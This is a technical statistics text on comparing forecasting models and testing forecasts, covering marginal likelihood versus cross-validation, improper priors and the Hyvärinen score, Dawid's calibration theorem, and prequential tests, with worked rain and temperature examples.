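Gneiting and Raftery wanted a version of Dawid's one-step-ahead score for data with no natural order. For each of the n observations, they draw a random training set from the others, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. The model learns from the training set and forecasts the observation, and the evaluator averages the logarithmic score over many draws. The sum of these averages over all observations is the random-fold cross-validation score, which an evaluator can estimate by simulation. Another proper rule, such as the CRPS, could replace the logarithmic score.

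Fong and Holmes later proved that, if the order of the data carries no information, the log marginal likelihood exactly equals the sum of n ordinary cross-validation scores, one for each p from 1 to n. Each is the average score per held-out observation over every way of holding out p observations and training the model on the rest. Gneiting and Raftery's random draw also gives every training-set size equal weight, so for Bayesian forecasts their score is the log marginal likelihood. The plug-in version is infinite for any record with both wet and dry days, because some training sets contain only one kind of day.

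For the learning model, the averages over all splits of the ten days are:

| Days in training set | Days held out | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.788 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.782 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.777 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.772 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.768 |

The ten averages add up to 7.745, the same total as the one-step-ahead forecasts. The last row is leave-one-out cross-validation, the most familiar version.

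Leave-one-out penalizes complexity much less than the marginal likelihood does. For n days, the learning model's leave-one-out total exceeds the score of the best constant by n ln(1 + 1/n), which is 0.953 for 10 days and never reaches 1. The marginal likelihood's penalty keeps growing, as the BIC table showed. If the true chance of rain is exactly 0.6, an evaluator who uses leave-one-out to choose between B and the learning model will pick the learning model about 16% of the time however long the record is, because chance variation improves its fit by more than 1 that often. With the marginal likelihood, this mistake becomes rarer as the record grows. Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, gives a related reason for preferring one-step-ahead forecasts. Cross-validation uses day 1 to forecast day 2 and day 2 to forecast day 1, which leaves an indirect bias that forecasting in sequence avoids.

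The sum also shows why the marginal likelihood depends so much on the prior. The first row of the table uses no data, so it scores only the prior. With 100 observations, a tenth of the terms come from training sets that average fewer than five observations. An evaluator who already has plenty of data and wants to know which model will forecast best may not care how the models did when they had almost none.

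Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5, and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. They varied the prior variance of the slope and the quadratic coefficient. They also proposed dropping the terms with small training sets. The last column includes only the terms with training sets of at least half the data, rescaled to 100 observations.

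| Prior variance | Model | Minus log marginal likelihood | At least half the data for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 158.82 | 153.21 |
| 1 | Line | 156.26 | 149.66 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 157.80 | 150.04 |
| 10,000 | Constant | 158.82 | 153.21 |
| 10,000 | Line | 160.81 | 149.68 |
| 10,000 | Quadratic | 166.93 | 150.08 |

With a prior variance of 1, the marginal likelihood favours the true model, the line, over the constant by a factor of 13. With a variance of 10,000, which makes slopes in the hundreds plausible, it favours the constant by a factor of 7. The data are the same in both cases, and the line's forecasts are nearly the same once it has been fitted to half of the data. The shortened score favours the line under both priors.

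The shortened score requires the evaluator to decide how much data to set aside for training, and different choices can give different answers. Fong and Holmes suggest holding out at most 90% or at most half of the data, depending on the problem. The score is also no longer fully coherent, and it isn't the log marginal likelihood under the original prior, so differences in it no longer turn the evaluator's prior odds into posterior odds. In the rain example, using at least five days for training cuts B's advantage over the learning model from a factor of 2.76 to 1.69, because the score leaves out the learning model's forecasts from its first five days of learning. An evaluator asking which hypothesis the whole record supports should count those forecasts, but one choosing a model to use from day 11 onwards has less reason to.

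## Comparing models when the prior is improper

In the simulation by Fong and Holmes, comparing models by marginal likelihood led to rejecting the true model once the prior on its slope was wide enough. Statisticians who want an uninformative prior often go further and use an improper one, a density whose total mass is infinite. An improper prior usually gives a sensible posterior, but its scale is arbitrary, and the Bayes factor depends on that scale.

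### An arbitrary constant in the Bayes factor

The learning model, in which every day has the same unknown chance of rain θ, could have the prior c/(θ(1 − θ)) instead of a uniform one, where c is any positive number. This density has infinite mass near 0 and near 1. After the ten days, the posterior mean is 0.6 whatever c is, because c cancels when the posterior is scaled to integrate to 1. But c does not cancel in the marginal likelihood, which is c times the integral of θ⁵(1 − θ)³ from 0 to 1, or c/504. B's constant forecast of 0.6 gave the record a probability of 0.001194, so the Bayes factor for B is 0.60/c. Setting c = 1 favours the learning model by 1.7 to 1, and setting c = 0.1 favours B by 6 to 1. Neither the data nor the prior's shape determines c.

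A proper but very wide prior causes nearly the same trouble. Suppose the errors of a temperature forecast are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The no-bias model sets their mean to zero, and the bias model treats it as an unknown θ with a normal prior centred on zero. Over 100 days the average error is 0.3 degrees, three standard errors from zero.

| Prior standard deviation of θ | Posterior mean of θ | Bayes factor for no bias |
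|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 111 |

The posterior hardly changes, but each tenfold widening of the prior multiplies the Bayes factor for no bias by about ten. The odds are almost 9 to 1 in favour of a bias in the first row and 111 to 1 in favour of no bias in the last. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. In the limit the prior is a constant density c over all values of θ, and the Bayes factor is 0.044/c. Even c = 1 is not a neutral choice, since a density of 1 per degree Celsius is 0.56 per degree Fahrenheit.

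Dawid and Musio regard the effect of the prior as typically negligible when the models have different numbers of parameters, because the term in ln n eventually outgrows it. This holds if the record is long enough. If the true bias is 0.3 degrees, each day adds 0.045 on average to the log Bayes factor for the bias model, so offsetting a prior a thousand times wider takes about 150 more days, and many data sets are shorter than that.

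### When the constant cancels

The constant doesn't affect the comparison if it appears in both models. *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) calls the integral of the likelihood times an improper prior the "fake evidence", and argues that it is a legitimate way to compare models when they all have the same parameters and the same prior. Someone could use it to choose between normal and heavier-tailed errors around the same unknown mean. When one model contains another, an improper prior is allowed only on the parameters the models share. The bias example fails this condition because θ appears in only one model.

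Another remedy uses some of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, and computes the Bayes factor on the rest. In the rain record, one wet and one dry day are enough. After days 1 and 2, the prior c/(θ(1 − θ)) becomes the uniform distribution, and c cancels. The remaining eight days, five of them wet, give a Bayes factor of 2.51 for B. Berger and Pericchi introduced this method, the intrinsic Bayes factor, in 1996. Here every choice of one wet and one dry day gives 2.51, but in most problems the result depends on the training data, so the analyst averages over many choices. Fong and Holmes derived their shortened cross-validation score by a different route, but it has the same form as one of these averages. They also note that the intrinsic Bayes factor doesn't work when there are far more parameters than observations.

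Dawid and Musio call such methods "contorted". Their own remedy keeps all the data and changes the scoring rule.

### The Hyvärinen score

A scoring rule is homogeneous if multiplying the forecast density by a constant leaves the penalty unchanged. The arbitrary c then drops out. The logarithmic score is not homogeneous, because −ln(cp) = −ln p − ln c. But the term ln c doesn't vary with the outcome, so the slope and curvature of ln p do not contain it. Aapo Hyvärinen built a score from these two quantities in 2005, to fit models whose normalising constants are too hard to compute. For a single quantity y and a forecast with density p, it is

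S(P, y) = 2 (ln p)″(y) + [(ln p)′(y)]².

When a forecast covers several quantities, the evaluator takes these derivatives with respect to each quantity and adds them up. Bernardo's theorem on local rules does not apply to this score because the score uses derivatives.

To see that it is proper, let q be the density the forecaster believes, and write g for the slope of ln p and h for the slope of ln q. Her expected penalty is ∫ q(2g′ + g²). Integration by parts turns ∫ qg′ into −∫ qgh, provided that qg vanishes at both ends of the scale. The expected penalty is then

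∫ q(g − h)² − ∫ qh².

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the divergence is the average squared difference between the two slopes. It is zero only when g = h everywhere, which means p is proportional to q.

The log density of a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ has slope −(y − μ)/σ² and curvature −1/σ², so

S(P, y) = (y − μ)²/σ⁴ − 2/σ².

For the earlier forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 23 gives a Hyvärinen penalty of 9/16 − 2/4 = 0.0625. With a standard deviation of 4, the penalty is −0.090, which is better. An honest normal forecaster expects a penalty of −1/σ². As σ grows, the penalty tends to 0, whereas the logarithmic penalty tends to infinity. An infinitely vague forecast therefore has a definite Hyvärinen score, which is needed to compare models with improper priors.

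### Scoring all the data at once

Dawid and Musio tested the remedy on the no-bias and bias models, with a flat improper prior on θ. Write y₁, …, yₙ for the errors and ȳ for their average. Under the bias model, the joint density of all n errors is proportional to exp(−½ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²). Taking derivatives with respect to each yᵢ gives these penalties for the whole record:

no bias: Σyᵢ² − 2n

bias: Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² − 2(n − 1).

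The first exceeds the second by nȳ² − 2, so the evaluator chooses the bias model when nȳ² is above 2. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which doubles the logarithmic score of the best-fitting parameter values and adds 2 for each parameter, gives the same rule. The equivalence holds for any set of normal linear models with the same known variance.

This approach shares AIC's weakness. If there is no bias, √n ȳ has a standard normal distribution for every n, and its square exceeds 2 with probability 0.157. An evaluator who scores all the data at once will therefore choose the unnecessary parameter about 16% of the time, no matter how long the record is, as with leave-one-out cross-validation.

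### Scoring one step at a time

The alternative is to score each day's forecast, given the earlier days, and add up the penalties. After i − 1 days the bias model forecasts a normal distribution centred on the average error so far, with variance i/(i − 1) to allow for uncertainty about θ. The penalty for day i is

(1 − 1/i)(Wᵢ² − 2),

where Wᵢ is the day's miss divided by the forecast's standard deviation. On day 1 the forecast is completely flat and the penalty is 0. The no-bias model's penalty is yᵢ² − 2 every day.

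If there is no bias, Wᵢ² and yᵢ² both average 1, so the expected penalty on day i is −1 for the no-bias model and −1 + 1/i for the bias model. The gaps of 1/i add up to about ln n + 0.58 over n days, while the random part of the total stays bounded. The next table uses these formulas, so it also assumes no bias.

| Days | Expected lead of no-bias model, all at once | Expected lead, one step at a time | Chance of wrong choice, all at once | Chance of wrong choice, one step at a time |
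|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.93 | 0.157 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.19 | 0.157 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.49 | 0.157 | 0.005 |

If there is a bias of θ, the bias model gains θ² − 1/i on average on day i, so its total lead grows in proportion to n. If the smaller model is true, that model's lead grows in proportion to ln n, so one-step scoring identifies the right model in both cases.

The drawback is that small biases take longer to detect. With a true bias of 0.1 degrees, the bias model does not take the lead in expected score until about day 700. Dawid and Musio found the same effect in more general linear models. If a simpler model's errors in the mean add up more slowly than ln n, it keeps the better score even though it is slightly wrong.

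The penalty for the whole record is the sum of Wᵢ² − 2 from day 2 onwards, and the one-step total is the same sum with each term multiplied by 1 − 1/i. These weights approach 1 quickly, so the difference between the two methods is surprising. But the terms average −1, so the weights raise the total by an average of 1/i on day i. These increases add up to about ln n, which is the entire penalty against the unnecessary parameter.

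### Order, grouping and a conjecture

The logarithmic score cannot produce this discrepancy, because its total is the same however the data are ordered or grouped. Fong and Holmes proved that only the logarithmic score has this property, and they name Dawid and Musio's score among those that lack it.

Under the bias model with a flat prior, errors of 1 and 2 get a joint Hyvärinen score of −1.5 but a one-step total of −0.75. The one-step total also depends on the order of the errors. For errors of 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.694 if they arrive in that order and 0.028 if the 3 comes before the 1. When data have a natural order, as daily forecasts do, the evaluator can use that order. A sample of patients or a map of soil measurements has no natural order. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, suggest averaging over random orders when the sample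 is small. As the sample grows, the average penalty per observation tends to the same limit in any order.

Gneiting and Raftery conjectured that their asymptotic equivalences between the one-step, plug-in and cross-validation totals would carry over to other proper rules, such as the CRPS. As with BIC, equivalence means only that the ratio of two totals tends to 1, so even if the conjecture is correct, the totals may not choose the same model. For example, when the bias model is true, its joint and one-step Hyvärinen totals are both close to −n, so their ratio tends to 1, yet one method of scoring chooses the wrong model 16% of the time and the other almost never does in a long record.

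A substitute for BIC would also need a new penalty for each scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is ½ ln n for every parameter. Under the one-step Hyvärinen score, Dawid and Musio found a penalty of (ln n)/σ² for an unknown mean and twice that for an unknown variance.

A weaker result holds for proper rules in general. If one of two forecasting systems is true, then under mild conditions it eventually has the lower total one-step score. The false system's total minus the true system's is the sum of the false system's divergences, which never decreases, plus a martingale, a running total whose expected next value is its present value. Under these conditions the sum of divergences outgrows the martingale. For a model with unknown parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the result holds for almost every parameter value.

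### Objections to the method

The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Dawid and Musio's article with three critical comments and a reply. The comments all raise the concern that a difference in Hyvärinen scores has no obvious meaning, whereas a difference of 3 in logarithmic score corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 20.

Katzfuss and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, considered exponentiating the difference to get a "pseudo Bayes factor". Any positive multiple of a proper score is still proper, so the analyst can rescale the score to make this factor as large or as close to 1 as she likes. In their *Rejoinder* (2015), Dawid and Musio agreed and added that the Hyvärinen score has units. If the 100 forecast errors typically scatter by 0.3°C around their mean, the one-step lead of the bias model is about 2.8, and its exponential is 16. In Fahrenheit, the same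 lead is 0.86 and its exponential is 2.4. The choice of model is the same in both units, but the strength of the evidence is undefined.

Hans and Peruggia (2015), in a second *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, asked why the evaluator should switch models where the difference in scores is zero. With the logarithmic score, that cut-off follows from equal prior probabilities and equal losses from the two possible mistakes. Dawid and Musio replied that it is natural to choose the model that has forecast best so far, and that any other fixed cut-off would also find the true model in the long run. They left open how prior probabilities should affect the cut-off, and without an answer the method chooses a model but doesn't supply posterior odds.

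Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, also objected to the lack of calibration. Dawid and Musio answered that anyone who takes a particular decision seriously should use the proper score derived from it, which avoids the calibration problem. This doesn't help much with improper priors, because a score derived from a decision is usually not homogeneous.

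The same discussants reported that score differences grew about a quarter as fast as log Bayes factors in their simulations. Dawid and Musio rejected the comparison because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Hans and Peruggia's algebra supports them by showing that when two normal forecasts have the same variance σ², the Hyvärinen difference is 2/σ² times the logarithmic one. Grazian and colleagues used a variance of 10, which makes the Hyvärinen difference a fifth of the logarithmic one.

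#### Parametrisation and the choice of rule

Grazian and colleagues pointed out that scoring a transformed outcome, such as the logarithm of a waiting time, changes the comparison. Dawid and Musio conceded this. For any transformation, a different rule reproduces the original comparison, but they could give no firm guidance on which scale to use, beyond suggesting that behaviour at the boundaries may matter.

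An exponential forecast for a waiting time x, with mean m, shows how much it can matter. The log density has slope −1/m and no curvature, so the Hyvärinen score is 1/m² whatever happens. A forecaster does best by stating an enormous mean. The proof of propriety breaks down because the density doesn't vanish at zero. On the scale of ln x the boundary disappears, and the score becomes

x²/m² − 4x/m + 1.

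If the true mean is M, the expected score is 2(M/m)² − 4(M/m) + 1, which is smallest at m = M, so the rule is proper again.

This may also explain one of Grazian and colleagues' simulations, in which the method often failed to recognise Pareto data when the rival model was normal. A Pareto density is highest at its lower limit and drops to zero below it. The method does not apply to the Laplace distribution, whose density has a kink at the centre, and Dawid and Musio accepted that this needs more work.

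Dawid and Musio chose the Hyvärinen score for its simplicity. The choice is itself arbitrary, since many other homogeneous rules exist and they know of no clear theoretical reason to prefer one. Grazian and colleagues preferred to treat the rival models as components of a mixture and estimate their weights, which allows improper priors on shared parameters. Dawid and Musio replied that an ordinary Bayes factor already allows such priors, and that the mixture method requires the models to have parameters in common.

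#### Outliers

Hans and Peruggia simulated 100 series of 101 observations in which each value was half the previous one plus normal noise with variance 1. In the rival model, each value was 0.1 times the previous one plus normal noise with variance 4. The true model had the better logarithmic and Hyvärinen scores in all 100 series. They then added 7 to the 50th observation of each series. After this change, the wrong model had the better logarithmic score in 10 series and the better Hyvärinen score in 50.

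The normal formula accounts for these numbers. The true model's expected lead over the series is about 34 on the logarithmic score and 58 on the Hyvärinen score. A miss of 7 reduces the logarithmic lead by ½(49 − 49/4) = 18, and the Hyvärinen lead by 49 − 49/16 = 46, because the Hyvärinen score divides the squared miss by the square of the variance. The outlier also worsens the next day's forecast, which reduces the leads by another 6 and 12. The remaining lead is about 10 on the logarithmic score and about zero on the Hyvärinen score, so the Hyvärinen score is about as likely to favour the wrong model as the true one.

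Dawid and Musio noted that the outlier affected only 2 of the 100 penalties, but they did not dispute the finding. Some proper scores resist outliers better than the likelihood does, but homogeneous scores are not among them. An analyst worried about both vague priors and outliers therefore cannot solve both problems by switching to the Hyvärinen score.

### Counts

The Hyvärinen score needs a smooth density, so it cannot score counts. Dawid, Musio and Columbu (2017), in *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data*, used a rule that depends only on the ratios of neighbouring probabilities, from which any constant cancels. If p(x) is the forecast probability of the count x, the penalty is

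½(x + 1)² [p(x + 1)/p(x)]² − x² p(x)/p(x − 1),

without the second term when x = 0. For a Poisson forecast with mean λ, this simplifies to λ²/2 − λx. It is half the squared error (x − λ)², minus a term that depends only on the outcome.

One simulation study drew counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 10 and from a negative binomial distribution with mean 9, both with variance 10, and scored the two models one step at a time with improper priors. Averaged over 100 series, the true model's lead grew linearly in both cases. In individual series the wrong model was still sometimes ahead after 1,000 counts, largely because the two models are so similar. If the data are Poisson, the best-fitting negative binomial has a variance only 12% too large, and even the logarithmic score would give the Poisson model an expected lead of only about 3 after 1,000 counts.

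### Larger models and models that are all wrong

For the normal examples, the posterior and the score have exact formulas. For other models, Shao and colleagues showed how to estimate the one-step score by sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a large set of trial parameter values and reweights them after each observation. This takes about as much computation as estimating a marginal likelihood, but the estimates are noisier.

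One study applied a version of the Hyvärinen score for counts to 41 pairs of counts of red kangaroos in New South Wales, made between 1973 and 1984. It compared three population models: a random walk, exponential growth, and growth that slows as numbers rise. The random walk did best under both the Hyvärinen and logarithmic scores. The researchers who first compared these models with Bayes factors had rightly worried about their vague priors, because widening the prior on the growth rate from ±10 to ±100 divides the marginal likelihood of the exponential model by about 10. The same change had an effect on the Hyvärinen score too small to distinguish from simulation noise.

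Shao and colleagues also proved, under strong conditions and for models that do not contain one another, that the Hyvärinen score eventually favours the model with the smallest divergence from the truth. When all the models are wrong, the Hyvärinen and logarithmic scores can favour different models however much data there is. In one example the data came from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 3. One model had an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1. The other had a mean fixed at 0 and an unknown variance, whose estimate settled near 19. The logarithmic score favoured the first model by 0.47 per observation, and the Hyvärinen score favoured the second by 1.05. The Hyvärinen score penalises forecasts that are too narrow more heavily, for the same reason that it is sensitive to outliers. Using it only to avoid the problem of an improper prior therefore also changes the criterion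 for a good model.

### Updating beliefs with other scores

So far the alternative score has judged the models, while Bayes' theorem has updated their parameters in the usual way. A different score can take over the updating as well. In general Bayesian updating, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out in 2016, the posterior is proportional to

(prior density of θ) × exp(−w × total penalty of θ),

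where w is a positive number. The logarithmic score with w = 1 gives Bayes' theorem. Other scores give a posterior for the parameter value with the lowest expected penalty, without assuming that the model is true.

In the rain record, a constant forecast θ has a total Brier penalty of 2.4 + 10(θ − 0.6)². With a uniform prior, the posterior is a normal curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1/√(20w), cut off at 0 and 1. The standard deviation is about 0.22 for w = 1 and 0.07 for w = 10, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary posterior. The analyst has to choose w, and her choice determines how certain she appears to be.

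Model comparison has the same difficulty. Fong and Holmes proved that the total is independent of the order of the data only if the evaluator averages exp(−w × total penalty) over the prior. By this measure, B beats the model with unknown θ by a factor of 1.9 when w = 1 and 5.6 when w = 10. If the prior is improper, the result again depends on its arbitrary constant, because the average is an integral over the prior.

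*General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) uses the Hyvärinen score to choose both the penalty and the multiplier. In robust regression, for example, analysts like penalties that level off for large errors, but exp(−penalty) then has infinite total mass as a density for the data, so the model is improper whatever the prior. The Hyvärinen score can still evaluate this model because the score needs only relative probabilities. The paper proves that, as the data accumulate, this method chooses the model closest to the truth in the score's divergence.

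The main attraction of scores other than the logarithmic score is robustness. In their 2014 overview, Dawid and Musio compared how much a single observation can shift the estimate of a normal mean. Under the logarithmic score, the shift grows in proportion to the observation's distance from the mean. Under the quadratic score, it is close to zero for distant observations. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) builds on a family of rules that includes both scores. It treats model selection as choosing the forecast with the best expected score on new data, and updates the parameters with a score-based posterior.

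Scoring rules also help when the likelihood is intractable. *Signature-Informed Selection Detection* (2025) studies such a model, in which natural selection acts on several genes at once. It updates the parameters with a kernel score, which is related to the energy score, can be estimated from simulated data, and is less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score.

*Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) is about reconstructing an image from a single noisy measurement. It uses random numbers to make two versions of the measurement, infers the image from one, and scores how well that inference predicts the other. The prior's constant cannot affect the score, because the score is computed from a posterior. The logarithmic score cannot detect errors in parts of the image that the instrument doesn't record, so for those cases the paper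 recommends directly comparing the images inferred from the two versions.

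## Testing one forecaster's record against the outcomes

Scores and Bayes factors can show which of two forecasters did better, but even the better one may not deserve belief. Judging whether a forecaster deserves belief requires what Dawid named absolute assessment, which uses only that forecaster's record.

### The calibration theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what a forecaster should think about her own calibration. His forecaster is coherent, meaning that all her probabilities come from one joint distribution over everything she might observe. Each evening, knowing the weather so far, she states her probability of rain for the next day.

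An evaluator then chooses a test set of days. It could contain every day, every Tuesday, the days with a forecast near 0.3, or the days that follow two wet ones. The only restriction is that, before seeing a day's outcome, the evaluator must decide whether to include that day. Otherwise, the evaluator could make even a good forecaster look bad by picking only the dry days.

By the theorem, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set never ends, the difference between the proportion of wet days in it and her average forecast for all the days in it tends to zero.

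The proof uses a martingale. Let gₙ be the outcome minus the forecast on the nth day of the test set, and define the running total

Uₙ = g₁ + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + … + gₙ/n.

The evening before each day, the forecaster expects the gap to be zero, because her forecast is her expected value of the outcome. The expected next value of U is therefore its present value, so U is a martingale. The variance of a single gap is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, and the gaps are uncorrelated, so the variance of Uₙ is at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41, for every n. A martingale whose variance stays bounded converges with probability 1. By Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the gaps tends to zero whenever the sum of gₙ/n converges, so the average tends to zero with probability 1.

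The probability of 1 is the forecaster's own, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the real weather will cooperate.

### Certainty about one's own calibration

Dawid thought his theorem damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose the forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature. Coherence commits her to treating the events "tomorrow's maximum is above my median" as independent tosses of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 maxima are above her medians, she has seen an event she gave a probability of less than one in a billion. Yet she can't conclude that her next median is probably too low, because it already takes the first 100 days into account.

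The same reasoning rules out the common advice to read a forecaster's next 30% as 20% if it has rained on only 20% of the days for which she said 30%. She already knew those outcomes when she said 30% again. A coherent forecaster has nothing to correct, so a forecaster who recalibrates is incoherent.

Dawid found this hard to accept because of a principle that Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen. Bad calibration is common, yet every coherent forecaster gives it probability zero in the long run. Dawid proposed treating one's own distribution as tentatively as a computer system's, and changing or replacing it when it fits the record badly. He acknowledged that this is close to classical hypothesis testing and has no clear logical rules.

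In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could state the distribution in the theorem, since it would have to cover a person's reaction to every future discovery in meteorology. He asked which finite record should persuade a forecaster that she is miscalibrated, since no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. The temperature example partly answers this question, because a coherent forecaster is also nearly certain about finite records, but there is still no agreed point at which she should give up her distribution.

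The theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) points out that someone who answers a series of questions without learning the results need not expect to be calibrated. Even when she regards the questions as interchangeable, she expects calibration only if she also regards them as independent.

### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid wondered whether some coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none could. In his counterexample, a fixed rule assigns each forecast a different actual probability of rain, so among the days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain tends to a value other than the forecast. Dawid gave a simpler version in the same year, in which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 0.5. The frequency of rain is then 1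 on days with forecasts below 0.5 and 0 on all other days.

Suppose a day is dry whenever the forecast probability of rain is at least 1/2, and wet otherwise. The learning model from the rain example forecasts (s + 1)/(k + 2) after s wet days out of k. Its first forecast is 1/2, so day 1 is dry. The next is 1/3, so day 2 is wet, and the next is 2/4, so day 3 is dry. The weather keeps alternating, while the forecast is 1/2 on every odd day and approaches 1/2 on even days. The average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain in the long run, but the forecasts are far off on both the odd days, which are all dry, and the even days, which are all wet.

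Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argued that they are not rare if size is measured by topology instead of probability. In the proof, two players take turns extending a sequence of wet and dry days by as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can keep going until the forecaster's average gap is at least 0.25 on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days. The second player can do this on every turn, so the forecaster is not calibrated in the long run. The sequences on which a forecaster is calibrated therefore form a topologically negligible set.

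Belot concluded that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain of succeeding at a task they know they would fail in most of the possible cases. This conclusion is persuasive only if one accepts his measure of size. By the same measure, the sequences of coin tosses in which the proportion of heads converges are also negligible, yet few people would conclude that real coins behave erratically.

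A forecaster can escape this trap by randomising. If she chooses between 0.49 and 0.51 by a private coin toss, an opponent who must fix the weather before the toss can't always put the outcome on the opposite side of 0.5 from her forecast. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Foster and Vohra showed that randomised forecasts can be calibrated on any sequence with probability 1. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extended the result to any given set of statistical tests. The method fails if the opponent sees the forecast chosen by the toss before fixing the weather. It also makes a good calibration record weaker evidence of expertise, since a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can produce one.

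### Assessing only the forecasts that were made

A forecaster may derive her daily forecasts from a complete probability distribution, but the evaluator sees only the forecasts. Dawid's weak prequential principle requires any assessment to depend only on the forecasts she issued and the outcomes that followed, not on what she would have forecast had the weather been different.

Dawid and Vovk give a plausible criterion that violates this principle. It compares each outcome with the probability the forecaster gave it before the first day, which for the learning model is ½ every day. If it rains on 80% of days, the model fails, although its daily forecasts soon approach 0.8. Another forecaster could give the same daily forecasts after starting from different expectations, or with no long-term expectations at all. The criterion would then give different results for identical records.

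An ordinary p-value can break the principle in the same way. Suppose a quantity takes the value 4 every day. One forecaster uses a normal distribution centered on half of the previous day's value, with a standard deviation of 1, and so forecasts a mean of 2 every day after the first. Another forecasts a mean of 2 with the same standard deviation on those days, whatever the earlier values were, so their forecasts are identical. An evaluator then calculates the probability of a value of 4 or more on some later day, given only what was known before the first day. This probability is 0.00027 under the first forecaster's distribution and 0.023 under the second's.

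The strong prequential principle requires the probabilities that an evaluator uses to interpret a criterion to be the same, at least in a long record, whatever full distribution the forecaster has, provided that the outcomes also come from that distribution. Dawid and Vovk describe this condition, the null hypothesis, as collusion in which nature hears the stated probability of rain each day and makes it rain with exactly that probability. A test that satisfies the principle can be run using only the forecasts and outcomes.

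### A test for rain forecasts

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid proposed such a test in 1993. For outcomes y and forecasts p, it uses

z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p).

If the forecasts are valid and the record is long, z has approximately a standard normal distribution. An evaluator working at the 5% level rejects the forecaster when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The denominator does not require the days to be independent. For any two days, the earlier gap is already known by the evening before the later day, and the later gap has an expected value of zero. The expected product of the two gaps is therefore zero, even if each day's weather depends heavily on the previous day's. This means the variances of the gaps add, and each variance is p(1 − p), where p is that day's forecast. A central limit theorem for martingales then gives the normal distribution. The test also requires no model, because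 the only probabilities in the formula are the forecaster's own.

The approximation requires the total Σp(1 − p) to be large. Dawid and Vovk suggest fixing a large number B in advance, waiting until the total first reaches B, and dividing the sum of the gaps by √B. A thousand forecasts of 0.001 add only about 1 to the total, so a long record of near-certain forecasts may contain little information.

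In the ten-day table, A's forecasts add up to 5.5, against six wet days, and their variance, the sum of p(1 − p), is 1.77. This gives z = 0.5/√1.77 = 0.38. B's forecasts add up to 6, so z = 0. C's add up to 6.68 with a variance of 0.83, so z = −0.75. None of the three comes close to rejection, but that is weak evidence in their favour, since B would have passed with any number of wet days from three to nine.

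The evaluator can also restrict the sums to a test set, as in the calibration theorem. On the five of the ten days that followed a wet day, the learning model's forecasts add up to 3.03, but only two days were wet, giving z = −0.95. On the four days that followed a dry day, its forecasts add up to 2.07 and three days were wet, giving z = 0.93. Because the two sets don't overlap, the evaluator can treat the two z values as independent and the sum of their squares, 1.77, as a draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.41, so the record gives no good reason to doubt the model's assumption that yesterday's weather doesn't matter.

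More generally, each gap can have its own weight ξ, as long as the evaluator fixes the weight before seeing the outcome:

z = Σξ(y − p) / √Σξ²p(1 − p).

The weights may even come from another forecaster's probabilities, in which case a large z discredits the first forecaster in favour of the second. (A likelihood ratio against a rival can also serve as a test of validity.)

### Testing a score against its own expectation

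A forecaster's probabilities imply how well she should expect to score. A's total Brier score was 0.73, but if A's probabilities had been right, the expected total would have been Σp(1 − p) = 1.77. David Spiegelhalter turned this comparison into a test in 1986. The difference between the Brier score and its expectation on one day is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p),

because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. Spiegelhalter's statistic is therefore the weighted z above with ξ = 1 − 2p.

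The same step works for any smooth proper rule. The tangent construction gives S(p, y) = H(p) + (y − p)H′(p), where H is the entropy, so the score minus its expectation is (y − p)H′(p). The slope H′(p) is 1 − 2p for the Brier score and ln((1 − p)/p) for the logarithmic score. The next table gives the results for both scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier total | 0.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Expected Brier total | 1.77 | 2.40 | 0.83 |
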